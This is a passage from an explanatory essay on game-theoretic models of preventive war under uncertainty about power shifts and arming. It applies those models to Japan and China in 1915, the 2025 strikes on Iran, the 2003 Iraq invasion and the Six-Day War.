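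Dong gives an example in which accidents delay the talks 45% of the time and the power shift raises the rising state's payoff from war from 0.35 to 0.8. The declining state will tolerate a delay if it puts the chance that it faces a rising state below 44%. But a delay raises that estimate, because a rising state always stalls while a static one is delayed only by accident. An initial estimate of 26% rises to 44% after one delay, so the declining state waits only if its initial estimate was below 26%.

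If the declining state could see the cause of a delay, it would punish deliberate stalling but tolerate accidental delays as long as its initial suspicion was below 44%. When the cause is hidden and initial suspicion is between 26% and 44%, any delay leads to war, even an accidental one. Below 26%, the rising state can stall safely and complete the shift.

Dong concludes that uncertainty can lower the risk of war when initial suspicion is low. The effect is weak because, in the equilibrium Dong uses for comparison, the risk is already zero when the cause is visible, since the rising state does not dare to stall. Hiding the cause does clearly increase the chance of a peaceful power shift.

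Repeated delays arouse more suspicion than a single delay. In a longer version of the model, the rising state has some chance of completing its shift in each period, and stalls until it does. Suppose that chance is 20% and the declining state starts with a suspicion of 10%. If talks stall and no shift appears, its suspicion rises to 16% after one delay, 26% after two, 38% after three and 53% after four. At some point it attacks. The rising state can therefore stall safely for only a limited time, which is shorter if the expected shift is larger.

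Suspicion grows in this way only if accidental delays are fairly uncommon. If accidents held up almost every negotiation, another delay would be weak evidence of the rival's intentions. Since no shift had yet appeared, it might even seem less likely that the rival was rising.

Dong's main example of successful stalling is China's response to the Twenty-One Demands, with which Japan tried to gain control over much of the Chinese government in January 1915. The Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, drew out the talks by citing his health and the need to consult the president. Meanwhile, China disclosed the harshest demands to Britain and the United States. Japan kept talking because it thought the war in Europe had left the Western powers unable to intervene, and so did not expect China's position to improve. When Britain and the United States objected, Japan dropped the most far-reaching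 demands. Stalling succeeded only in part, since Japan ended the talks in May with an ultimatum and China accepted the remaining demands.

### Iran before the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military commanders on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Both governments said they were preventing Iran from getting a nuclear bomb.

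There had been an earlier alarm. In Bas and Coe's data, the United States and Israel thought from 2003 to early 2005 that Iran was within four years of getting a nuclear weapon. The Americans then changed their estimate to 2010 at the earliest. Bas and Coe tentatively assume that one or both governments seriously considered attacking in 2003 and 2005. The episode looks like the crises in their model that end with a reassuring report. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had stopped its work on weapon design in the autumn of 2003, around the time the alarm began.

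By 2025 there was little dispute about how soon Iran could have enough fissile material for a bomb. Bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90%, and most of the work of reaching that level is done by the time uranium reaches 60%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, reported in May that Iran had 408.6 kg enriched to up to 60%. The agency estimates that about 42 kg is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for nine. The US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could probably make the weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in less than a week.

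A usable weapon takes longer. Engineers have to turn the enriched uranium into metal, build explosives that compress it evenly and, if a missile is to carry it, make the device small and sturdy. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on the day of the attack that Iran could have a weapon within a year and perhaps within months. American officials told reporters that Iran was up to three years from being able to build one and deliver it to a target. These estimates may conflict less than they seem to, because a crude device is much easier to make than a warhead.

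The sharpest disagreement was over whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. In March the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme suspended in 2003. In June, after President Trump dismissed this view, she said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to finish one. These statements could both be true, because Iran could be able to produce a weapon quickly without having decided to do so.

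The IAEA said in May that it had no credible indications of a continuing, undeclared weapons programme in Iran. But it could not confirm that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful, because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel claimed to have intelligence that Iranian scientists had made concrete progress on weapon components, but it published too little for outsiders to judge the claim.

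In the model's terms, Iran had almost completed the first stage in view of inspectors, while any work on the second was hidden. Israeli leaders who believed that this work was under way had the motive Bas and Coe describe. But the model assumes that a rival always keeps working toward a weapon. If Iran had deliberately stopped just short of one, it had almost no chance of finishing it until it changed its mind, and measuring its uranium could not show when that would happen.

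Iran had enough 60% uranium for one bomb by late 2022, but Israel waited more than two years to attack, so the size of the stockpile does not explain the timing. The most visible change by 2025 was a fall in the likely cost of a war. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and in October 2024 its aircraft had destroyed much of Iran's air defence. Netanyahu has said that he ordered preparations for an attack that November, months before the assessments of spring 2025. In the earlier illustration, halving the cost of war lowers the arrival rate that leads to an attack from 33% to 11%. Israel could therefore have decided to attack without changing its view of Iran's progress.

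Other motives may have mattered. Israel also wanted to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles, which threatened its cities even without nuclear warheads. Netanyahu's coalition was unstable and had survived an attempt to dissolve parliament the day before the attack. The United States was negotiating with Iran, and Trump's 60-day limit had just run out. Dong's model would suggest that patience with the talks had ended. But Israel opposed any deal that let Iran keep enriching uranium, so it also had reason to attack before the talks could succeed. Israel's control of Iranian airspace had made it much less dangerous for the United States to join in.

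Evidence that came out later in 2025 did not settle whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. American estimates of the damage also differed: an early assessment, leaked in June, suggested that the attack had set Iran's nuclear program back by only months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was up to two years. In September the IAEA estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on the eve of the attack, but Iran had suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and inspectors could not verify where the material was.

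The strikes had therefore damaged the programme and made it harder to see. In the illustration, when the chance of a definite report falls from 20% to 10%, the declining state tolerates five blank periods instead of six, and the share of cases that end in a premature war rises from 12% to 25%.

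## When the decision to arm is hidden

Bas and Coe assume that the rival always works on the weapon, so their models cannot represent the dispute over whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) treat arming as a choice the rival may make in secret. They first published the theory in 2013 and applied it to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq.

Debs and Monteiro argue that earlier bargaining models dealt only with power shifts that governments do not control, such as those caused by different rates of economic growth. But a government that wants a nuclear weapon has to choose to invest in it now and wait for the benefit, and a threat of attack might persuade it not to start.

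### The order of moves

The simplest version of the model has two periods.

1. The rising state decides whether to arm. Arming has a cost, k, and the new weapons are not ready until the second period.
2. If the rising state is arming, the declining state sees unambiguous evidence of it with probability s, the detection probability. Otherwise it sees nothing. There are no false alarms: a state that is not arming never produces such evidence.
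3. The declining state attacks or proposes a division of the stake. The rising state accepts the proposal or fights.
4. In the second period, the rising state has its new weapons if it armed and there was no war. The two states then settle according to their strength at that point.

In this model, war stops the arming, but the two states go back to bargaining afterward. In the earlier models, war settled the contest permanently.

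A declining state that sees no sign of its rival arming cannot tell from that alone whether the rival is not arming or is hiding it well.

### When peace holds

Let E be the effect of arming, which is the extra share of the stake that the new weapons would bring the rising state, discounted to today. Let C be the cost of war to both sides together. Peace holds if any of these conditions is true:

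- **E ≤ k.** The weapons are worth less than they cost, so the rising state does not arm.
- **E ≤ C.** An attack would cost the declining state more than it would save. The rising state can arm without fear, and power shifts peacefully.
- **(1 − s)E ≤ k.** The rising state would gain from arming only if it escaped detection, and the chance of that is too small. It does not arm, and the declining state has no reason to worry when it sees nothing.

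The declining state weighs all of C, not just its own share, because it makes the offers in this model and so keeps everything saved by avoiding war.

If the declining state always sees arming (s = 1), the last condition is always true, so there is no war however large the shift would be. This is nearly the opposite of Powell's result, in which a large shift that both sides can see coming leads to war. The results differ because Powell's rising state grows stronger automatically, whereas here it chooses whether to arm. A larger shift makes the declining state's threat to attack more believable, which deters the rising state from arming. In Debs and Monteiro's view, the rising state's inability to promise not to arm can cause war only if arming might go unnoticed.

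### Why both sides gamble

Suppose the effect of arming is 0.4, the cost of war is 0.2, the cost of arming is 0.1 and the detection probability is 0.5. None of the conditions for peace is met. The effect of arming exceeds both costs, and even after allowing for detection, arming is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, twice the cost of arming.

No pair of fixed plans can last in this situation. If the rising state never armed, the declining state would never attack without evidence, and the rising state could then profit by arming. If the rising state always armed, the declining state would always attack, and the money spent on arming would be wasted. Each side must therefore be unpredictable to the other. The probabilities describe how unsure each government must be of what the other will do, and do not require either to choose at random.

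Let q be the chance that the rising state arms. If the declining state sees no evidence, the chance that its rival is arming anyway is q(1 − s)/(1 − qs). Attacking costs C, while waiting risks the loss of E. The declining state is undecided when the two are equal:

E × q(1 − s)/(1 − qs) = C, which gives q = 1/[s + (1 − s)E/C].

In the example, q is 2/3. When no evidence appears, the chance that the rival is arming falls to one half. Half of 0.4 is 0.2, which equals the cost of war.

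Now let a be the chance that the declining state attacks without evidence. The rising state gains from arming only if it escapes both detection and an attack on suspicion, so it is undecided when

(1 − s)(1 − a)E = k, which gives a = 1 − k/[(1 − s)E].

In the example, a is 1/2. Out of six such crises, the results would on average be:

- In two, the rising state arms, the declining state sees it and attacks.
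- In one, the rising state arms unseen, and the declining state attacks on suspicion.
- In one, the rising state arms unseen and gets its weapons.
- In one, the rising state does not arm, and the declining state attacks it by mistake.
- In one, the rising state does not arm and there is no attack.

War occurs in four cases out of six, a probability of 2/3, and a quarter of the wars are mistaken. William Spaniel, a political scientist who has written about the model, points out that the declining state does no better on average than if it had simply gone to war. The peaceful cases don't help it, because in half of them its rival gets the weapons.

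| Detection probability | Rising state arms | Attack if there is no evidence | War | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 67% | 71% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 17% | 62% | 6% |
| 0.75 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |

Better detection quickly makes mistaken wars rarer, but it barely reduces the overall risk of war until the detection probability reaches 0.75. At that point, arming is too likely to be detected to be worthwhile, and the risk of war drops from about 60% to zero. A modest improvement in intelligence may therefore barely change the risk of war or nearly eliminate it, depending on how likely detection already is.

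Oddly, the rising state arms more often as detection improves, until detection is good enough that it stops arming altogether. If the declining state has good intelligence and still sees no sign of arming, it has less reason to suspect the rising state, so it would stop attacking on suspicion unless the rising state armed more often.

If the weapon is more powerful, so that the effect of arming is 0.6, and everything else stays the same, the probability of war rises from 2/3 to 3/4 and the share of wars that are mistaken rises from 1/4 to 4/9. When the declining state sees no evidence of arming, it attacks two times in three. The rising state responds by arming only half the time, so more of these attacks hit a state that is not arming. Peace now requires a detection probability of about 0.83.

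### Why lasting wars are more often mistaken

Bombing a factory may delay a rival's weapons programme by a few years, while overthrowing its government may stop the programme for decades. In a longer version of the model, a preventive war stops the rival from arming for a fixed number of periods, after which it can try again.

The table below applies Debs and Monteiro's formulas to the same numbers, with a detection probability of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. The effect of arming is still 0.4, but the rising state now receives it as a small gain in every later period. Each chance shown is for a single period in which the rival can arm.

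| Periods for which a war stops arming | Rising state arms | War | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0% | none |
| 6 | 82% | 71% | 13% |
| 10 | 35% | 59% | 55% |
| 20 | 20% | 55% | 72% |
| Forever | 17% | 54% | 77% |

A war that stops arming for only five periods is not worth fighting, so the rising state arms and the declining state tolerates it. If a war would stop arming for longer, the declining state becomes willing to fight on weaker suspicion, so the rising state arms less often. But the declining state still attacks without evidence half the time, because attacking less often would make arming worthwhile again. As arming becomes rarer, a growing share of these attacks hit states that are not arming.

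The declining state might instead pay its rival not to arm. If a war works for ten periods, a payment of about 0.011 per period would be enough, and the declining state would pay up to about 0.026. The wars in that row of the table would then happen only if the two governments failed to agree on a payment. But if the effect of arming were 0.8, the payment would have to be about 0.032, more than the declining state would give. Debs and Monteiro observe that concessions also make war more tempting, because a successful war disarms the rival without any payment.

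### What Washington feared in Iraq

The ceasefire after the Gulf War of 1991 banned Iraq from developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States suspected Iraq of breaking this ban for more than a decade before invading on 20 March 2003. After the invasion it became clear that Iraq had no such weapons and no consistent programmes to make them.

Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* that the main American motive was to stop Iraq from getting a nuclear bomb. On their account, American leaders expected a bomb to protect Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, from any outside attempt to remove him. They expected a war against a non-nuclear Iraq to be fairly cheap, as the Gulf War had been, but thought deterring or deposing Saddam would cost vastly more once he had a bomb. In the model's terms, E was very large compared with C.

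A declining state therefore prefers war once the chance that its rival is arming exceeds C/E. That threshold was one half in the earlier example, but if the harm from a rival's weapon were a hundred times the cost of war, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. Debs and Monteiro connect this with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which held that the United States should treat an unlikely but catastrophic threat as if it were certain.

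They explain the timing by the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which reduced the government's trust that its intelligence agencies would see a threat in time. In the model, this means a lower probability of detection. The attacks also made a nuclear Iraq seem more dangerous, because officials feared, on flimsy intelligence, that Saddam might give a bomb to terrorists. The model allows for such a sudden change, since a small loss of confidence in detection can move two states from safety to a 60% risk of war.

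But the attacks provided no evidence about Iraq's ability to hide a reactor or an enrichment plant. By the end of 2002, UN inspectors were back in Iraq for the first time in nearly four years, which should have made detection more likely. The argument about timing depends more on how American leaders felt about their intelligence than on how good it was.

### What inspections could show

Under heavy pressure, Saddam agreed in September 2002 to readmit the inspectors. Debs and Monteiro describe the results as ambiguous. They also quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who judged that no responsible analyst with the intelligence then available could have concluded that Iraq's programmes had ended.

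The inspectors' findings on nuclear weapons, however, were fairly clear. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Most of the open questions concerned chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear findings are a problem for an explanation based on fear of an Iraqi bomb. But inspectors who find nothing cannot prove that there is no programme, and in the model a declining state that sees no sign of arming may still attack.

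Spaniel argues that hidden information cannot explain the Iraq War. By the middle of February 2003, about 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait, and Saddam could see that the threat was serious. Iraq then became more open with UN inspectors. Hans Blix, who led them, recalled in his memoirs that Iraqi officials had become "almost frantic in submitting material" and had not denied access. Spaniel reasons that if the United States was going to war because it lacked information, this was the time to negotiate. The Bush administration ignored the change and invaded the next month.

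Spaniel also thinks the model understates what a deal could achieve. Even inspectors who cannot see everything can close off the cheapest places to build a weapon. This raises the cost of arming, so a rival will accept less in return for not building the weapon.

In their reply, Debs and Monteiro call Blix's memoirs retrospective and apologetic, and note that his reports to the UN were ambiguous up to the invasion. They add that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no programme, fear of failing to detect a later one might have been enough to cause war.

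Their own formulas do not quite support this last claim. A declining state that knew for certain that its rival was not arming in the current period would do better to wait one more period, because waiting would delay the cost of war. The gain is small, about 0.03 compared with a cost of war of 0.2 in the illustration where a war works for ten periods. The expense of keeping an army ready in Kuwait might outweigh it, but the model does not include that expense.

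### Why Iraq did not clear its name

If Iraq had no weapons, it seems strange that Saddam did not do everything he could to prove it. In the model, the declining state offers its rival only what the rival could get by fighting, so a rival that is not arming does equally well in peace and in war and has no reason to prove its innocence. This does little to explain Saddam's behavior, since he hardly did as well in war as in peace. He lost power and later his life.

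A state may hide whether it is armed because the doubt can protect it. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) models a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse to let a big power inspect it. Inspections would reveal whether it was armed, and an unarmed state could then no longer hope to frighten anyone. By refusing, it can get some of the protection of weapons without paying for them. Ambiguity therefore substitutes for arming and reduces the spread of weapons. But it also keeps the big power from learning when there is nothing to attack, and Baliga and Sjöström find that it does not always protect the small power.

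They also let the big power send messages that do it no harm in themselves, such as demands for inspection. A tough message can bring about inspections when the big power values them most. But if tough messages had no drawback, the big power would always send them, and the small power would learn nothing from them. In their model, tough messages must therefore also come with a greater risk that the small power arms.

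David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that Saddam kept his weapons programmes obscure to deter Iran and to discourage rebellion among Iraq's Shia majority. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, also concluded that he valued the ambiguity, and it named Israel as another audience. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* analyses a similar position, in which one adversary would attack the country if it were weak and another would attack if it were building up its strength. The country cannot reassure the second adversary without tempting the first, so staying ambiguous can be its best policy, depending on how aggressive the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

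*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) gives an explanation that relies less on bluff. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes in the past, and from 1991 to 2003 its leaders had to decide how much to admit. Further revelations made the UN unlikely to lift its economic sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. The leaders also could not rely on their subordinates to carry out their wishes, which made any policy of disclosure harder to follow. In later work based on new primary sources, Braut-Hegghammer describes disagreements inside the Iraqi state over what to disclose or deny.

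If Saddam was bluffing, a credible threat of invasion should have persuaded him to stop, and Spaniel believes it did, but a few weeks too late. If the problem was past cheating and disorder inside the government, even a sincere decision to disclose everything might not have convinced anyone. Blix's account of frantic cooperation is consistent with both explanations.

### David Lake's objections

Lake had already examined the war in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010/11). He credited bargaining theory with identifying the strategic problem between the United States and Iraq, including Iraq's inability to promise that it would not develop weapons. But he thought misjudgment and self-deception on both sides had caused the war, and that the theory could not account for them. He debated the question with Debs and Monteiro on the political science blog Duck of Minerva in the summer of 2013.

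Private information and commitment problems exist everywhere, so Lake doubted that they could explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which really was building a bomb. Debs and Monteiro answer that North Korea could do terrible damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons alone. A preventive war would therefore have been very damaging, and the threat already limited what Washington could do to North Korea, so a North Korean bomb would change less. In the model, a state in this position can arm without being attacked, as North Korea did. The comparison is reasonable, but it uses two cases whose outcomes Debs and Monteiro already knew, and nobody measured E or C independently.

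Lake's most direct objection was that the Bush administration felt no uncertainty. He wrote that everyone in it was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing the weapons, so it acted as if it had full information, even though that information was wrong. Debs and Monteiro counter that officials were unsure whether Saddam was arming and doubted they would catch a later attempt in time.

The intelligence record is closer to Debs and Monteiro's description. In an official estimate of October 2002, most American agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, but the State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the case compelling. The disagreement matters less to the decision to invade than it seems to, because a government that attacks at any suspicion above C/E will attack whether it is 60% sure or completely sure, as long as C/E is below 60%.

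In Debs and Monteiro's model, governments attack innocent states because they see no sign of arming and cannot tell whether there is none or it is hidden. The Bush administration also relied on evidence of Iraqi weapons that turned out to be false, and the model does not include false evidence. Lake asked why the administration came to believe what the Clinton administration had not. Debs and Monteiro concede that their approach cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much. They also concede that the administration demanded an exceptionally high standard of proof that Iraq was disarmed, and they point out that support for the war went far beyond the administration.

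They also deny that Saddam's many audiences caused the war, because he had been addressing them for over a decade without an invasion. This is a good argument that the audiences don't explain the war's timing, but it doesn't show that the war would have happened without them. If Saddam had not cared what Iran thought, he might have cooperated fully years earlier, and American suspicion might never have grown so strong.

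Lake's objection about costs is harder to answer. The administration measured success by the removal of Saddam and neglected what it would take to govern Iraq afterward. Lake suspected that this was partly deliberate, since a realistic estimate would have weakened public support. In the model, both governments know the cost of war. If American leaders had expected the war's actual cost, they might have preferred living with the risk of an Iraqi bomb. A low expected cost helps explain the decision to go to war, but the model does not explain why the estimate was low.

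A Washington Monthly commentary adds that the theory does not account for the occupation. It argues that occupying and democratising Iraq was part of the plan from the start, and that a country that only wanted to stop a weapons programme could have bombed it. The longer version of the model suggests a possible reply, which is that air strikes would only have delayed a programme whose location nobody knew, while a new government might have ended the danger for good. If that was the reasoning, the model predicts that wars like the one in Iraq will often be mistaken.

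The occupation has a simpler explanation if weapons were not the main reason for the war. Joseph Stieb, in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), divides the scholarship into two schools. The security school holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly to protect the United States from the combined threat of Iraqi weapons and terrorism. The hegemony school holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, including by spreading liberal democracy. Debs and Monteiro's explanation works only if the security school is at least largely right. If the hegemony school is right, better evidence about Iraq's weapons might have removed the public case for war but not the motive.

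## When the size of the shift is unknown

A rising state often knows better than its rival how much a new weapon would change a war, because its engineers have tested the weapon. In the running example, suppose that a shift next period will cut the declining state's chance of winning from 0.9 to either 0.8 or 0.5. The rising state knows which, but the declining state will find out only when the shift arrives, when it can no longer fight at the old odds.

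War now is worth 8 to the declining state. The best peace is worth 9.1 if the shift is small and 6.4 if it is large. A declining state that thinks both sizes equally likely therefore expects 7.75 from peace, and it attacks. If m is the chance that the shift is large, war and peace are equally good when

9.1 − 2.7m = 8,

which makes m about 41%. Above that figure the declining state attacks, even if the shift would have turned out small. (This assumes that the declining state sets the terms after the shift. Otherwise even the small shift leads to war.)

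The table compares this case with one where both governments know the size of the shift. A "small riser" is a rising state with a small shift ahead of it, and a "large riser" is one with a large shift.

| Chance that the shift is large | Risk of war if both states know the size | Risk of war if only the rising state knows | Share of wars that are mistaken if only the rising state knows |
|---|---|---|---|
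| 20% | 20% | 0% | none |
| 40% | 40% | 0% | none |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 20% |

Uncertainty about the size of the shift can therefore prevent a war or cause one. When the declining state's suspicion that the riser is large falls below the threshold, a large riser completes its shift in peace, although the declining state would have attacked if it had known the truth. Above the threshold, the declining state attacks even a small riser, which neither side would have wanted with full information. These mistaken attacks are most common just past the threshold. At a suspicion of 42%, war is certain, and 58% of these wars are against small risers.

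### Why a small riser cannot buy trust

A small riser would like to prove that it is small, but even offering to give up the whole stake until the shift arrives would not prove it, because a large riser would make the same offer. War today is worth nothing to either of them, while giving up everything now and reaching the shift in peace is worth 0.9 in today's terms to the small riser and 3.6 to the large riser.

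A small riser can't distinguish itself from a large one by making a bigger sacrifice. The small riser would give up as much as 0.9 to avoid war, but the large riser would give up as much as 3.6, since it has more to gain from reaching the shift. The large riser would therefore be willing to match any sacrifice the small riser would make. Being eager to make concessions doesn't show that a state is harmless, and a suspicious government might even read it as a bad sign.

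Claims about the size of a shift, like denials of arming, do not resolve the uncertainty unless someone can check them. Bas and Coe find the same for claims about a programme's progress. In the two-size example, perfect inspections would let a state with a small rise prove it, so refusing to admit inspectors would reveal a large rise.

The rising state could also limit the weapon itself. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why states facing a dangerous shift bargain only over territory and other benefits when they could bargain over their future strength. He proves that no shift, however large or fast, leads to war in a model where states know everything about each other and can also trade military capabilities. One of his examples is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union's bargaining power would have grown sharply once its missiles in Cuba were ready, and it and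 the United States avoided war by negotiating over them.

In the two-size example, a limit on the weapon can prevent war even though a payment cannot. Suppose the rising state offers to cap its strength so that its rival's chance of winning never falls below 0.8. A small riser loses nothing under the cap. A large riser loses most of its gain but still accepts, because it prefers the 0.9 it would keep to a war worth nothing. The declining state no longer needs to know which riser it faces, but it does need to know that the cap is holding, which may be just as hard to observe as the size of the shift. Chadefaux himself names other obstacles, including domestic politics and third parties. For example, a country that gives up weapons to reassure one neighbour may tempt another to attack.

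### When neither side knows

With an untried weapon, even the government that is building it may not know what it will do in a war. The declining state's calculation stays the same. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, it can replace q in the earlier condition for war with the average chance of winning after the shift:

q̄ = 0.5m + 0.8(1 − m).

At m = 41%, the average q̄ is about 0.68, the break-even figure for a shift of known size. An even chance of a harmless or a decisive weapon therefore has the same effect as a middling weapon whose strength everyone knows.

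Disagreement about the size of the shift matters less than disagreement about the present balance of power. In Slantchev's formula, war comes when each side is too confident of winning today. But in this example the rising state already concedes everything it can, however powerful it thinks the weapon will be, so the outcome depends only on the declining state's estimate.

Few governments are indifferent to risk. A cautious state fears an uncertain shift more than a certain shift of the average size, but that does not necessarily make it attack sooner. Suppose the declining state values a share of the stake by its square root, so that half the stake is worth 71% as much as the whole. With even odds between the two sizes, and the same demands from its rival after the shift, the best peace is worth 8.75, slightly less than the 8.79 it would be worth if the state knew that the average shift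 was coming.

But the same caution has a far larger effect in the other direction. A state without this caution valued the peace at only 7.75 and attacked. War is still worth 8 to the cautious state, but it stays at peace because war is the bigger gamble. War leaves a state with everything or nothing, while peace leaves it with 0.9 or 0.6 of the stake.

Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, argue that real states behave roughly this way, on average growing more prudent as the outcome of a war becomes harder to predict. They study uncertainty about who would win a war now, not about the size of a later shift. A government may face both kinds at once, in which case the first discourages war while the second encourages it.

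### The chance to find out first

So far, the declining state has learned the size of the shift too late to act on it. It can often learn earlier, for example by watching a rival's weapons tests. Suppose the two sizes are equally likely and the shift may come one period later than before. If it does, the declining state learns the size while it is still strong. It can then attack if the shift is large and settle if it is small.

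If the news is sure to come in time, waiting is worth 1 for the first period plus nine-tenths of the average of 8 and 9.1, or about 8.7. This is better than attacking now, which the state would do if it could not learn anything. It keeps waiting unless the chance that the shift arrives before the news is above about 74%.

Waiting to learn the size of a shift prevents mistaken wars, but it does not always reduce the number of wars. A state that puts the chance of a large shift at 30% would stay at peace if it could not learn the size, but if it can learn the size in time, it attacks in the 30% of cases in which the shift turns out to be large.

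### Estimating the future from the record

*Peaceful Uncertainty* (2017), also by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, models how states estimate the chance of a large shift in power. Each state estimates future shifts from both sides' past and present capabilities, and revises the estimate as new evidence arrives. Bas and Schub apply the model to sudden changes in the balance of power, which theorists have long thought dangerous because the state that benefits has a "window of opportunity" that may soon close.

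In the running example, having to estimate the shift can keep such a state from attacking. Suppose two countries have been evenly matched for years, until one falls into turmoil and the other's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.9. If the favoured state knows that its chance will return to 0.5 next period, it attacks now. But it has only the record to go on, and while the long period of balance suggests that its advantage will fade, the latest evidence suggests that it may last. If it thinks there is an even chance that the advantage is permanent, the best peace is worth 8.2 and it does not attack. It attacks only if it puts the chance of a return to 0.5 above about 56%.

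This is one reason models with perfect foresight can predict too many wars. In these models, the favoured state foresees every advantage that will later disappear and attacks each time. A government working from the record has to average over the advantages that fade and those that last. Its forecasts are therefore usually milder than what happens, and fewer are alarming enough to make war worthwhile.

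Uncertainty could also make war more likely if a government is pessimistic. A government that puts the chance of losing its advantage at 60% would attack every time, including in the four in ten cases where the advantage would have lasted. So the peaceful effect depends on large shifts being rare enough, or hard enough to foresee, that the average forecast stays below the threshold. Bas and Schub conclude that uncertainty favours peace on balance. They still find that commitment problems cause wars, but fewer than earlier models predict.

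They report that tests on power shifts and wars between states support their model. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) argues that most tests use the power states had, while the theory concerns the power leaders expected them to have. It forecasts each state's future strength and finds that a state with better expected chances of winning in the future is more likely to be attacked. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a dissertation, also measures how uncertain such forecasts were at the time. It finds that large expected shifts provoke war less when they are more uncertain.

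Together, these results show that expected shifts lead to war, but less so when states are unsure of them. The weak point is the measurement of expectations. The last two works use a statistical forecast in place of what governments believed, and a leader may have been far more alarmed, or far calmer, than the data warranted. Bas and Coe's test on nuclear programmes was closer to the theory in this respect because it used the estimates of American intelligence agencies, though it covered far fewer attacks.

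### When nobody knows what the next weapon is

A government may be unsure even what technology is coming. Bas and Coe study this in a part of their 2012 model where neither state yet has the new weapon and either might get it first. Let p0 be state A's chance of winning now. Let pA be its chance if only A gets the weapon, pB if only B gets it, and pAB if both do. If λA and λB are the two arrival rates, the expected change in A's chance of winning by the next period is

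λA(1 − λB)(pA − p0) + (1 − λA)λB(pB − p0) + λAλB(pAB − p0).

If the two states are equally likely to succeed and would gain equally from it, their expected gains cancel out and neither has much to fear. The danger comes when one state is much closer to success than the other.

Suppose the two are evenly matched and only B is close to the weapon, which would cut A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1. With the usual costs and discount factor, war today is worth 4 to A, and A attacks if B's arrival rate is above 33%. If A also expects B to attack once it has the weapon, to stop A from copying it, the threshold drops to 17%, because A can no longer expect a peaceful settlement after the shift.

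In Bas and Coe's model, fear of a later attack is a reason to fight now, because the advantage can pass back and forth. Declining states in Fearon's and Powell's models have no such reason, because power always moves towards the same side and that side does best by waiting. In Bas and Coe's model, war can break out before anyone has the weapon, even in cases where a monopoly on it would have been peaceful.

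This argument assumes that the two governments have some idea of what the weapon will do. Bas and Coe argue that if they don't know what the next important technology is, they have to average over everything it might be. Most new technologies barely change the balance between two states, so the expected shift is small and gives neither side a reason to attack. In the running example, suppose that one new technology in twenty would cut the declining state's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.5 and that the rest would not change it. The expected fall is then 0.02, far below the 0.22 that leads to war.

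Bas and Coe infer that this kind of war should be rare in eras when every state has similar weapons and nobody can foresee the next great change, and more common when a powerful weapon already exists somewhere and is still spreading, as with firearms in the nineteenth century and nuclear weapons since 1945. Great powers that invent weapons to use against each other may therefore cause wars in distant regions.

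For the same reason, they advise a country that supplies arms abroad to change its deliveries slowly, match them to what the other side receives, and hide coming changes as far as it can. Hiding changes is risky, however. In the two-size example, secrecy prevents war only while suspicion is low, and a neighbour that already expects a large delivery may attack because it cannot find out the actual size.

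Bas and Coe's claim that most technologies matter little is plausible, but they don't support it with a count of past inventions. The claim is also least useful for technologies that governments know about but have not seen fully used in war, such as AI. A government that has heard of a technology can judge it specifically instead of averaging over every possible invention, and it may find that technology alarming.

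### The Six-Day War

Bas and Coe use the nuclear bomb in the Middle East as an example of a weapon that both sides could assess in advance. Israel defeated Egypt, Syria, Jordan and Iraq in the war of 5 to 10 June 1967. At the time, Israel and Egypt both had nuclear programmes, but neither had a weapon it could deliver. Both had watched other countries get the bomb, so Bas and Coe expect them to have had a reasonable idea of what it would do for each of them. A bomb would have let Israel make up for its smaller population and lack of room to retreat, and it would have made Egypt's technological weakness matter less.

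Israel was much closer to success. By the reasoning above, this gave Egypt a motive to attack before Israel finished. Bas and Coe draw on the historian Shlomo Aronson, who argues that Israeli leaders feared this and saw the Egyptian troops moving into the Sinai as preparation for an attack on their nuclear programme. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez go further and claim that the Soviet Union was determined to stop the programme, flew reconnaissance missions over Israel's nuclear sites, and gave Egypt false reports of Israeli war preparations to provoke a crisis. Israel then destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground to protect its reactor at Dimona.

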